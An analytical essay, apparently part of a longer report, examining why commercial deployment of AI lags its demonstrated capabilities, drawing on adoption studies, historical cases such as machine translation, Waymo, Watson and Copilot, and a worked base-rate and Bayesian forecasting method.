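Sceptics most often quote the figure that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots have no measurable effect on profit. It comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally and colleagues, 2025), a report by Project NANDA at MIT, and many later papers repeat it unchecked. Their descriptions of the evidence behind it also vary. *The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) lists 150 interviews, about 350 survey responses and 300 deployments. *The GenAI Divide* describes interviews with people from 52 organizations, 153 survey responses collected at four industry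 conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed projects, none of which is a random sample of pilots.

The larger problem is that the 95% includes the 80% of organizations that never piloted a specialized AI tool. According to the report, 60% of organizations had evaluated such a tool, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use. A quarter of the organizations that ran a pilot therefore succeeded. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, the report's figure for successful use was 40%.

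The researchers also judged success by what users and executives said about the effects on productivity or profit, so a company that had never tried to measure the benefit could count as having none. The research ended in June 2025, before any of the models that now lead the tests on professional work were released. Project NANDA develops technology for networks of AI agents, and its report recommended systems that remember and adapt, so the researchers had a stake in the diagnosis too.

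A quarter may be a fair guess at the share of pilots that were succeeding in early 2025. That is a modest success rate, but it is five times as high as one in twenty.

Costa accepts the 95% figure and explains it with what he calls the Deployment Wall, six stages from choosing a model to realizing business value. If about 61% of projects pass each stage, about 5% pass all six. But Costa says his rates are illustrative, and six invented rates can be chosen to produce almost any total, so matching the 95% figure is not evidence for his explanation.

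He also argues that models can't be the obstacle because the leading ones have nearly equal scores on standard benchmarks. But on the Remote Labor Index, the best model's score is well over twice the fifth-best's. Equal scores would show that it matters little which model a company buys, but they wouldn't show that any model is good enough, because all of them could lack the same ability.

Costa, who works for a technology services company, is more convincing about the practical obstacles. An assistant that searches a company's files must not show the payroll to an intern, for example, so somebody has to connect it to the system that controls what each employee may see. That work can take months, and no benchmark measures it.

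### Missing ability

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks slow adoption is mostly an excuse for what the models can't do. In *Thoughts on AI progress* (December 2025), he argued that if AI systems were like human employees on a server, companies would adopt them very quickly. Such a worker could read all of a firm's messages and documents within minutes. Hiring a person is risky because her abilities are hard to judge in advance, but a firm that had found one good AI worker could make as many copies as it liked. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and AI companies were collecting a tiny fraction of that. Patel concluded that their systems must be far less capable than those workers.

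Patel considers learning on the job the most important ability. His earlier essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), compares using a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When one makes a mistake, the teacher sends him away and writes more detailed instructions for the next, who has never played either. Nobody would learn to play like this, however good the instructions were. Patel had spent about a hundred hours building tools to help produce his podcast, so his view didn't come from an unwillingness to change how he worked.

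Ordinary hiring partly supports Patel's argument. US employers hire about five million people a month without waiting decades for their institutions to adapt. But firms already know how to employ people, who can sign contracts, hold professional licences and be sued. A hospital can't let an unlicensed system prescribe drugs, even if the system is as good as a doctor. Patel's argument is therefore strongest for work that needs no licence and weaker where the law requires a responsible person.

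A shortage of computing power would also slow deployment, because even a perfect AI employee could be put to work only as fast as data centres were built to run it. Exame notes that OpenAI has acknowledged it lacks the capacity to meet demand, and Anthropic paid extra for its short-term supply. About half of Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments falls after 2030.

If Patel is right, sales should respond within months when models gain or lose useful abilities, which the other explanations don't predict. That has happened at OpenAI. Brockman credited the third-quarter recovery largely to two products launched in July, GPT-5.6 Sol and ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer office tasks. NDTV Profit links the stall since September largely to the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2. The customers' institutions can hardly have changed that much between July and November. But OpenAI also cut prices aggressively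 and hired a new head of revenue in August, so the timing supports Patel's explanation but doesn't prove it.

### Slow adoption

The best-known case for a slow transition is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change the world. They separate four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and organizations rearrange their work to benefit. Progress at the first stage can be very fast without speeding up the last, because organizations, laws and habits change at their own pace.

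They expect adoption to be especially slow in high-stakes uses. One example is a tool hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, it missed two thirds of cases, partly because one sign it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Hospitals are right to insist on long trials after failures like this.

Popular use of generative AI grew faster than this account might suggest. In a survey cited by Margondai and colleagues, 39.4% of US adults under 65 had used it within two years of ChatGPT's release, almost double the rate for personal computers three years after they appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that trying something is different from relying on it. The same research implied that generative AI assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours. If it makes those hours 25% more productive, then:

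0.5% × 25% = 0.125%, and 3.5% × 25% = 0.875%.

Labour productivity across the whole economy would see a one-time rise of less than 1%. Even if the share of hours rose to 20%, the gain would be 5%, spread over the years it took to reach that share, which is far below 30% growth a year.

OpenAI uses the more hopeful term "capability overhang" for a similar gap, between what its models can do and what people get from them. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (January 2026) reported that the typical power user of ChatGPT used about seven times as much of its advanced reasoning as the typical user. Since both can use the same kinds of model, the difference can't come from the models alone.

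But heavy users may have more suitable work. A programmer and a plumber could both be using ChatGPT as much as is sensible, and the programmer would use it far more. Showing an overhang would require comparing people who do the same job. OpenAI also has a stake in the idea, which implies that customers are to blame for low use and should buy more of the product.

If slow adoption is the main obstacle, the value of today's models should keep rising for years even if researchers never produce a better one. Patel expects much less from that scenario. Anthropic's customer list fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account fairly well. More than half of the Fortune 500 companies pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but $100,000 is about the cost of one employee, and these companies have tens of thousands. So although most large firms have bought AI, relatively few can have rebuilt their work around it.

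The two camps agree on more than their essays suggest. The sepsis tool was slow to gain trust because it didn't work well, which is a failure of ability. Kapoor also co-wrote the Princeton study that found agents too unreliable for unsupervised work. The camps disagree mainly about what would happen if a reliable, human-like AI employee went on sale tomorrow. Patel would expect firms to hire it at once, especially if it could install itself, while Narayanan and Kapoor would still expect decades of adjustment.

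### Investment that the accounts leave out

Firms may also be building something valuable that statistics don't record. The economic historian Paul David described the classic example, the electric motor, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in the early 1880s. By 1899, electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s.

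A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Owners built upwards and packed machines close to the shafts. Many of the first to electrify replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept everything else, so they gained little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor. They could then put up cheaper single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest. All this required new factories, and owners didn't want to scrap old ones that still ran.

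*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites David for the general lesson that productivity gains can be delayed until organizations change. His history is also consistent with the other explanations, since electricity became much cheaper over those decades and motors improved. AI won't necessarily face the same delay, because a firm can rearrange an office much faster than it can rebuild a factory.

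Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson built a theory of productivity measurement on this pattern in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose that 100 employees each produce $100,000 of goods a year, or $10 million in total. For two years, ten of them stop producing goods and redesign the firm's work around AI. Measured output drops to $9 million, and productivity appears to fall by 10%. The redesign work is worth $1 million a year, but the statistics omit it because the firm doesn't sell it. In the third year, all 100 employees produce goods again and each makes 15% more than before, so output rises from $9 million to $11.5 million, or 28%. The statistics understated productivity during the redesign and then overstated its growth. On a graph, the dip and steep rise resemble a J.

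Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that, after correcting for such hidden investment in computers and software, US productivity at the end of 2017 was almost 16% higher than the official measure.

The J-curve theory's weakness is that a failed redesign looks like a successful one for the first two years. If the new process never works, the firm has lost $2 million, but during the dip its managers can still say that the gains are coming. The theory can be tested only once enough firms have had time to come out of the dip.

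The productivity J-curve predicts that firms adopting AI will at first do worse than similar firms that don't. If slow adoption alone explained the lag, adopters should simply gain sooner. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran et al., 2025) tested this prediction with Census data on US manufacturers. Adopters did lose productivity and profit in the short run, and those that had started before 2017 grew more strongly later. The later growth applies only to firms that survived, so it overstates how well adopters did overall. The data also end in 2021, before ChatGPT, and mostly concern AI in factories, so they can't show that law firms or banks are following the same path.

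### Telling the explanations apart

Flat profit figures like McKinsey's are useless for choosing between these accounts, because all of them predict low profits now. They disagree about other things:

| What would we observe? | If ability is missing | If adoption is slow | If investment is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a clearly better model appears | Sales jump within months | Sales change little at first | Firms spend more on reorganizing |
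| At firms that have just adopted AI | Small gains, limited to suitable tasks | Gains soon after they change their work | Losses before gains |
| If models stopped improving | Value soon levels off | Value rises for years | Measured productivity rises as redesigns finish |

The reason deployment trails capability seems to differ by type of work. Customers have adopted AI for programming very fast, and Anthropic's revenue is hard to explain otherwise. Much of the shortfall in programming arises after the code is written, in review, testing and finding users, so teams will have to reorganize to get the full benefit. In the design and media projects of the Remote Labor Index, even the best model fails more than half the time, and reorganizing would not make a client accept a design with a misshapen bathroom.

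Hidden investment is hardest to judge for generative AI, because the statistics that would reveal it come late. The hidden investment that the J-curve describes is the weeks staff spend on training, cleaning up data and redesigning their work, which few firms track. It excludes spending on data centres, because national accounts already record buildings and computers as investment.

Researchers could separate the effect of a model's ability from the effect of slow adoption by following companies that keep using the same model while newer ones come out. If those companies still get more from it each year, their own slow adoption was holding them back. If their gains level off after a few months and rise again only when they upgrade, Patel is closer to the truth. AI companies already have much of the data for such a study, because they record which model each customer uses and how much.

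## How long earlier promises took to become services

People have demonstrated AI systems and promised services based on them since the 1950s, so we know how some of those promises turned out. In the table, a paid service is free of special conditions once anyone in the area it covers can buy it without an invitation and without a company employee standing by. "Wide use" is a looser judgement that ordinary people or most of a profession use the service routinely.

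| Case | Public demonstration | What was promised, and by when | First paid service without special conditions | Wide use | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | January 1954 | Translation in important fields within three to five years | Early 1980s | From the late 1990s | Free and everywhere |
| Driverless taxis | October 2005 | In 2012: open to ordinary people within five years | October 2020, in part of Phoenix | Not yet | About 15 US markets, no freeways |
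| AI better than radiologists | 2012, on everyday photos | In 2016: within five years, perhaps ten | None for general reading of scans | No | Many assistants, few replacements |
| IBM Watson in cancer care | February 2011 | Medical products within two years | Mid-2010s | Never | Withdrawn |
| Programming assistants | June 2021 | A commercial version, no date | June 2022 | By 2024 | A main source of AI revenue |
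| General chatbots | November 2022 | Nothing specific | February 2023 | Within months | Over a billion weekly users |
| Household humanoid robots | September 2022 | Orders within three to five years | None known | No | Open |

These cases are famous, have well-documented dates, and were deliberately chosen to include slow, fast and unfinished ones. The count of four slow cases and two fast ones is therefore not evidence that AI promises usually run late. Famous cases also tend to be extreme, because people remember embarrassing forecasts and enormous successes. A list like this misses middling cases such as Google Duplex, which phoned a hairdresser in a demonstration in May 2018 and was booking restaurant tables for some phone owners by the end of that year.

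Selecting cases by their promises also biases the sample toward slow ones, because companies have more reason to talk about the future when they don't have a finished product to release. The two fast cases came with almost no forecast.

### Machine translation

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences into cards, and a computer printed English translations within seconds. *Electronic Translation* (1954), in the *Journal of the Franklin Institute*, called the result "an unqualified success". Leon Dostert, the Georgetown University linguist who led the work, predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" machines might well be translating several languages in important fields. IBM's Cuthbert Hurd expected a purpose-built translating computer within the same period, according to a press report in Hutchins (1994).

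The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules. One rule handled *gyeneral mayor*, which becomes "major general" in English. The dictionary attached the number 21 to *gyeneral* and 110 to *mayor*. When the computer reached a 110, it checked for a preceding 21 and, if it found one, swapped the two words.

Hutchins (2004) explains in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* why the demonstration worked so well. Most of the 60 or so sentences were about chemistry and followed a few fixed patterns. The others, which impressed the journalists most, relied on dictionary entries designed for the demonstration. No word had more than two possible translations, and there were no questions or negatives.

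Dostert acknowledged that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other, and he called the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk", after the Wright brothers' first flight. The comparison should have made him more cautious, because the first scheduled passenger airline didn't begin flying until ten years after that flight.

His group got no official funding until June 1956, and after a few months' study it abandoned the 1954 approach. Ten years of better-funded research followed. In 1966, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which the US funding agencies had set up, found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators. American funding then largely ended. The 1954 demonstration had raised expectations, and it also made Georgetown's later systems look worse. One of ALPAC's main arguments was that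 people had to edit the output of those systems, while the 1954 output had needed no editing. Hutchins considers this comparison invalid because the early program had been built around its own sample.

Adding more rules couldn't solve the main problem, the endless supply of unusual sentences. In 1960, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the example "The box was in the pen." A reader knows the pen is a child's playpen because a box doesn't fit inside a writing pen, but no grammar rule contains that fact. Later translation systems avoided much of this problem by learning from millions of translated sentences, which required computers and digital archives that didn't exist in 1954.

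But some people found even bad translations useful. In the 1960s, scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used raw output from a later Georgetown system to find out what Russian papers were about. The search engine AltaVista put free translation online in 1997, and the public used it even though the results were often comical. Wide use therefore came 43 years after the demonstration. Good general translation, which Dostert's audience thought it had seen, arrived about two decades after that, with neural networks. Translation spread in 1997 mainly because anyone with a browser could try it for free, and a bad translation of a holiday website did little harm.

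### Driverless cars

In March 2004, the US defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless cars across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best car travelled about seven miles. In October 2005, five cars finished a 132-mile course. The teams had received the route as a list of coordinates two hours before the start, and the course had no pedestrians. Two years later, six cars finished a course with traffic on a closed military base.

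Google recruited several of the engineers and gave them ten difficult 100-mile routes in California. The cars had completed them all by late 2010, though the team could retry each route until it had one clean run. In 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. Selected members of the public began riding in Phoenix in 2017, with an employee behind the wheel. The project, by then a company called Waymo, opened a fully driverless service to the public there in October 2020, 15 years after the desert race.

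Regulation explains little of that delay, because Arizona had allowed driverless cars on its roads by 2017. Rare situations and the harm an error can cause explain much more. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. In October 2023, a car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year, even though Cruise had already sold driverless rides.

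Once Waymo's service worked, it grew quickly. Waymo reported its first million miles without a human driver in 2023 (Waymo, 2023), and by June 2026 it had driven 271 million. Weekly paid rides rose from about 50,000 in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026), which counts 15 markets. In September, Waymo began opening its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

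Extrapolating from the fastest period would still have produced too high a forecast. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* noted that Waymo's weekly rides had grown 25-fold in two years, to 250,000 in April 2025, and called a million "more than likely" by early 2026. The actual figure was about half a million.

Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about three crashes instead of 58. The company makes this comparison itself, but it uses crash reports that it must file with the federal safety regulator, and Quartz (2026) notes that the research has passed peer review. The comparison is strong evidence about city streets but weaker evidence about deaths alone. US drivers cause roughly one death per 80 million miles, so only three or four would be expected over 271 million miles. The human benchmark also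 excludes freeways, where Waymo has had the most trouble lately.

Twenty-one years after the desert race, unusual situations still limit Waymo's service. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the state barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November and that the company stopped freeway rides in every market. It was the second halt of the year. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco said that an automated car can identify everything on the road but often "can't understand context" (quoted in WFTV, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*, 2026).

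It isn't clear how close Waymo's taxi service is to covering its costs. Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their California miles without a passenger in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second. The service also still has labour costs, because remote staff helped a car about four times per 100 rides.

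### Musk's promises

Elon Musk has promised self-driving Teslas almost every year for a decade. These are some of the promises that had a date:

| Date | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No such drive by then |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | None |
| October 2024 | Production of the Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel, starts in 2026 | Kept |
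| July 2025 | Robotaxis available to about half the US population by the end of 2025 | Two areas, with an employee in the car |
| July 2025 | Customers' own cars drive unsupervised in some areas by the end of 2025 | Now expected in the second quarter of 2027 |

The 2016 promise came in the same month as Tesla's staged self-driving video. The latest postponement also changed what customers will get. Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* (2026) reports that an owner's car will drive unsupervised only as part of Tesla's robotaxi network, in the districts it serves. Owners who paid for self-driving software but have an older onboard computer won't be able to run the unsupervised version.

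But Tesla now offers some of the service it promised. Engadget's *Tesla plans to start selling Cybercabs by the end of the year* (2026) reports that the company began offering Cybercab rides in Austin in September, less than two years after unveiling the car. UA.News' *Tesla names Q2 2027 timeline for unsupervised FSD in US* (2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxis had driven nearly 2 million miles without supervision by the end of that month. Waymo had driven more than 130 times that distance by June.

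Musk's missed dates are good evidence about him but weaker evidence about driverless cars, because one optimist's repeated forecasts are not independent.

### Radiology

In autumn 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told a Toronto audience that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. His confidence came from rapid progress in image recognition, which his students had set off in 2012 by winning a photo-labelling contest.

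The ten years have now passed. In 2025, the United States offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology, and the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Reading images takes up only about a third of a radiologist's working time, by one estimate. The rest goes to tasks such as talking to other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. Most of the software looks for only one condition at a time. A program that finds bleeding in the brain may miss a tumour beside it, so a radiologist still has to read the whole scan and the program saves her little work. Regulators must also approve each tool, and someone has to be liable when it misses a cancer.

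An earlier generation of this software shows that wide use can bring little value. US regulators approved a program for marking suspicious spots on mammograms in 1998, and insurers paid extra for its use. In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues reported, based on about 429,000 mammograms, that the software made readings less accurate. In 2008, doctors were still using such programs on about three quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues compared more than 600,000 mammograms read with and without the software and found no improvement in accuracy.

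Newer systems do better when hospitals reorganize the work around them. In a Swedish trial of 80,000 women, AI picked out the mammograms that needed two readers instead of one. Results published in 2023 showed that this reduced reading work by 44% while finding at least as many cancers. Europe has also certified a program that reports healthy chest X-rays without a radiologist. Hinton may well be right about the direction, but the first tasks AI is taking over are much narrower than a radiologist's job.

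### Watson in cancer care

IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. Within days, IBM announced that it planned to have medical products in 18 to 24 months. It did sell some, including Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Hospitals in several countries had bought it by the middle of the decade.

Watson's performance on the quiz gave little indication of how much errors would matter in medicine. Watson answered "Toronto" when asked about a US city with two particular airports, but it lost only $947 and still won the match. Quiz questions also have short answers that someone has already written down, while cancer specialists may disagree about a patient whose records are incomplete and full of abbreviations.

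The University of Texas's MD Anderson Cancer Center spent about $62 million on its own Watson project and shelved it without using it to treat patients. In 2018, the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations by Watson for Oncology. That product's training had relied on a small number of invented patients, with treatments chosen by specialists at one New York hospital. IBM later withdrew the product, and in 2022 it agreed to sell much of its health business.

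Watson reached the market roughly on time but failed there and never came into wide use, so its delay to wide use cannot be measured. Leaving it out of an average would make the products that succeeded look more typical than they are.

### Programming assistants

GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code, introduced Copilot in June 2021. Copilot suggests the next lines of a program as the programmer types. A year later, anyone could buy it for $10 a month. In a large 2024 survey by the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, 62% of developers said they were using AI tools.

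Copilot wasn't especially reliable. Researchers at New York University had it write 1,689 programs in situations where security mistakes are common, and about 40% of them were vulnerable. GitHub reported in 2023 that users accepted only about 30% of suggestions. A driverless car that chose the right action 30% of the time would be unusable, but a programmer can reject a bad suggestion in a second or two.

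Easy distribution helped Copilot as much as tolerance for errors did. Copilot was an add-on to Visual Studio Code, already the most popular code editor, so developers could install it in minutes and use it without a licence or any change to how they worked.

Microsoft had shown an OpenAI model writing code on stage in May 2020. Counting from that demonstration, the delay doubles from one year to two, which is still very short.

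### General chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". For most people, the demonstration and the service were the same web page. A $20 monthly subscription followed in February 2023, by which time ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week.

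The causes resemble those for Copilot. People already had browsers and phones, and they could ignore a bad joke or rewrite a clumsy email. When errors were more serious, users faced the consequences. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after one of the lawyers used ChatGPT for research and they filed a brief citing cases that didn't exist. OpenAI could sell a product with that flaw because it wasn't offering legal representation.

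The delay for chatbots is much longer when counted from earlier attempts. ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, held typed conversations in 1966, 56 years before ChatGPT. In 2016, Facebook promoted chatbots as a new way to deal with businesses, but most disappointed. Two weeks before ChatGPT, Meta released a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model for science, and withdrew it after three days because it produced convincing nonsense. Someone choosing cases in mid-November 2022 might have picked Galactica and concluded that chatbots weren't ready. ChatGPT is in the table because it succeeded, so its two-month delay is close to the shortest one could expect.

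### Household humanoid robots

Tesla showed a walking prototype of its humanoid robot, Optimus, in September 2022. Musk expected to price it below $20,000 and to take orders within three to five years, the same range that Dostert had given for translation. The five years end in September 2027. In January 2026, Musk said that Tesla would probably be selling the robots to the public by the end of 2027.

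A smaller company, 1X, began taking orders for a household robot called Neo in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month, with the first deliveries planned for 2026. When a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried it, an employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled everything it did, and the robot took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. 1X planned to use remote operators for chores its robots hadn't learned, which counts as a special condition in the table.

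Nearly everything that slowed the other cases also applies to home robots. Every home is different, and most contain obstacles such as stairs, pets and fragile objects. A heavy robot could injure a child if it fell. Its hands and batteries have to last for years at a price families can afford, and worn joints can't be fixed with software updates. Remote control could shorten the wait by making robots useful before they are autonomous and by recording examples for them to learn from, if customers accept a stranger seeing inside their homes.

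Statisticians call a case like this censored, meaning it hadn't finished when the data were collected. The delay since the Optimus prototype is at least four years, and the final figure could be five years or thirty.

### Delays across many technologies

Economists have measured delays for much larger and less selective sets of technologies. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, 2010) covered 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after it was invented, though the delay was shorter for newer technologies. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

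The 45-year average doesn't predict how long American firms will take to adopt AI. It includes poor countries that waited generations for railways or telephones, while the country where a technology originates may start using it almost at once. Comin and Hobijn also measure from invention, which may come long before a convincing demonstration, to the start of adoption in a country, which may come decades before most people benefit. They estimate when adoption started from the shape of the later growth in use. Every technology in the study eventually spread, so the study doesn't measure how many inventions never did.

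A 2018 study by Comin and Mestieri found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they begin using new technologies, but falling further behind in how intensively they use them. The same could happen with AI. A chatbot can reach almost every country within weeks of its release, but Bengio and colleagues find that more than half the population uses AI in some countries and probably less than 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

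## Setting base rates and revising them after a demonstration

Delays in past cases ran from weeks to decades, so a forecaster who wants to know when the next demonstrated product will go on sale has to turn a list of cases into a probability. That takes six steps:

1. Define the event so that two strangers would score it the same way.
2. Choose the reference classes before looking at how their cases turned out.
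3. Separate the conversion rate (the share of demonstrated capabilities that ever become deployed services) from the delay of those that do.
4. Keep the censored cases, the promises that are still open.
5. Compute the rate.
6. Adjust it for whatever is unusual about the new case.

Whether a prediction came true can depend on how its terms are defined. Supervised rides in Phoenix in 2017 could count as Google keeping Sergey Brin's five-year promise, but by a stricter definition Google was three years late. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 has the same problem. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* first restates the prediction so that events could prove it true or false, then gives it a probability of about 6%.

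The choice of reference class can also bias the forecast. For the booking agent, a forecaster should compute one rate from chatbots and another from machines that act without supervision, and report the range. If she chooses a class after seeing the outcomes, she can easily pick the one that gives the answer she wanted.

The third step can be written as a formula:

P(service within t years) = conversion rate × share of converted cases that took t years or less.

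If half of all demonstrated agents eventually become services, and 40% of those do so within three years, the chance that a demonstrated agent becomes a service within three years is 20%.

### What drug developers know and AI forecasters don't

Drug developers have good data on both factors. US law requires companies to register most clinical trials after the first phase within weeks of enrolling the first patient, so drugs that fail stay on the record. In 2021, the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry body, calculated from ten years of data that 7.9% of drugs entering first-phase trials won approval, and that the successful ones took 10.5 years on average. Someone who studied only approved drugs could learn how long they took, but would miss the 92% that failed. In 2019, Chi Heem Wong, Kien Wei Siah and Andrew Lo used other data and put the approval rate at 13.8%, so the method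 of counting still matters.

Nobody keeps a register of AI demonstrations. A company that shows an agent on stage and quietly drops it leaves behind a video at most, so the share of demonstrations that become deployed products is unknown. A researcher could build a small register after the fact by listing, for example, every AI product that Google showed at its developers' conference in May 2018 and finding out what became of each. Taking the list from the conference programme would prevent hindsight from influencing which cases were included.

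### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose a register lists ten promises. Companies kept six of them, after 2, 4, 6, 9, 11 and 16 years. The other four are still open after 5, 8, 10 and 15 years.

The kept promises took 48 years in total, or 8 years on average. That average is too low as a forecast, because it ignores the promises that people are still waiting for. The oldest open one will take more than 15 years if the company keeps it at all. Its final delay is unknown, but the forecaster can count the years it has already waited. The four open promises have waited 38 years, which brings the total to 86:

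r = 6 / (48 + 38) = 6/86, or about 7% a year.

If the rate stays constant, the chance that a company keeps a promise within t years is 1 − e^(−rt).

| Treatment of the four open promises | Rate per year | Expected delay | Kept within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out (6/48) | 12.5% | 8 years | 31% |
| Count the years they have waited (6/86) | 7.0% | 14.3 years | 19% |

Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate. A 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 2.6% to 15% a year, so the three-year chance could be anywhere from 7% to 37%.

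The constant rate is also an assumption, and it implies that companies eventually keep every promise. If a company has abandoned its product, the forecaster should count the promise as a failure in the conversion rate. Counting it as open would give it the same future chances as the other open promises.

### The historical cases

The same calculation works for the seven historical cases, with rough dates. Five of them led to a paid service without special conditions, after about 28 years (machine translation), 15 years (driverless taxis), 4 years (Watson), 1 year (programming assistants) and 0.2 years (chatbots). The other two have not yet led to one, after 14 years for AI that reads scans in general and 4 years for household robots. Across all seven cases, that is five services in about 66 years of waiting.

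| What the forecaster counts | Cases ÷ years waited | Rate per year | Within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paid service, all seven cases | 5/66 | 7.6% | 20% |
| The same, with chatbots dated from ELIZA in 1966 | 5/122 | 4.1% | 12% |
| The same, without chatbots and programming assistants | 3/65 | 4.6% | 13% |
| Wide use instead of a first service | 3/96 | 3.1% | 9% |

The last row counts Watson's years only until 2022, when IBM agreed to sell the business. Treating the case as open until then is generous, since the product failed.

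The 20% is close to the figure from the invented example by coincidence, and it deserves little more trust than that figure. The cases were hand-picked, and changing one starting date almost halves the result. The two fast cases alone would give a 99% chance within three years. A single rate therefore describes neither the fast products nor the slow ones well, and the forecaster learns more by asking which group a new product resembles. That depends on how serious a mistake would be, how quickly a user can spot it, and whether people can start using the product without changing anything else. The booking agent falls between the two groups because it needs no new equipment but spends its customers' money, so 20% is a reasonable starting point for it.

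### How far a demonstration should move the estimate

Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Here the hypotheses are that the booking agent will be on sale within three years and that it won't. A 20% chance is odds of 0.25. The probabilities below are invented.

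| Demonstration | Probability if the agent will be on sale in time | Probability if it won't | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An edited video | 90% | 90% | 1 | 20% |
| A live booking to a city the audience picks | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 27% |
| A month of unsupervised bookings for strangers, with every result published by outside testers | 45% | 5% | 9 | 69% |

The edited video should not change the estimate, because every case in the reference class also began with a demonstration and the base rate already reflects that. A new demonstration should raise the estimate only if it is better evidence than the earlier ones were. Raising the estimate for an ordinary demonstration counts the same evidence twice.

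The live booking is slightly better evidence because the presenter can't choose an easy city. But an agent that works for only half of trips still has a good chance of completing the booking, and it may never be good enough to sell.

The month of bookings has a high ratio because a company without a nearly finished product would almost never get through it, even though fewer than half of the companies with a good agent would agree to the test. Because most companies with a good agent would decline, the lack of such a test is only mild evidence against a company. The ratio is 55% to 95%, or 0.58, which lowers the estimate from 20% to 13%.

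Repeated demonstrations provide less evidence than they seem to. Five live bookings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would have a combined ratio of 7.6 and raise a probability of 20% to 65%, but only if they were independent. An agent that has completed a booking for Lisbon will probably complete one for Porto, so the second demonstration adds little evidence.

The ratio also depends on what the forecaster is trying to predict. The Riemann proof is overwhelming evidence that AI can contribute to research mathematics, but only weak evidence about when an agent that books trips will be on sale, because the proof would have been about as likely whether that agent was months or years away.

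Writing down the ratios before the demonstration helps, because nobody is excited yet. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that governments set explicit, observable triggers for reassessing a forecast, such as an AI system completing software projects that last several weeks by itself.

### Multiplying the five steps

A forecast of economic transformation needs all five premises of the argument from a demonstration, so its probability is a product:

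P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1 to 3) × P(5 given 1 to 4).

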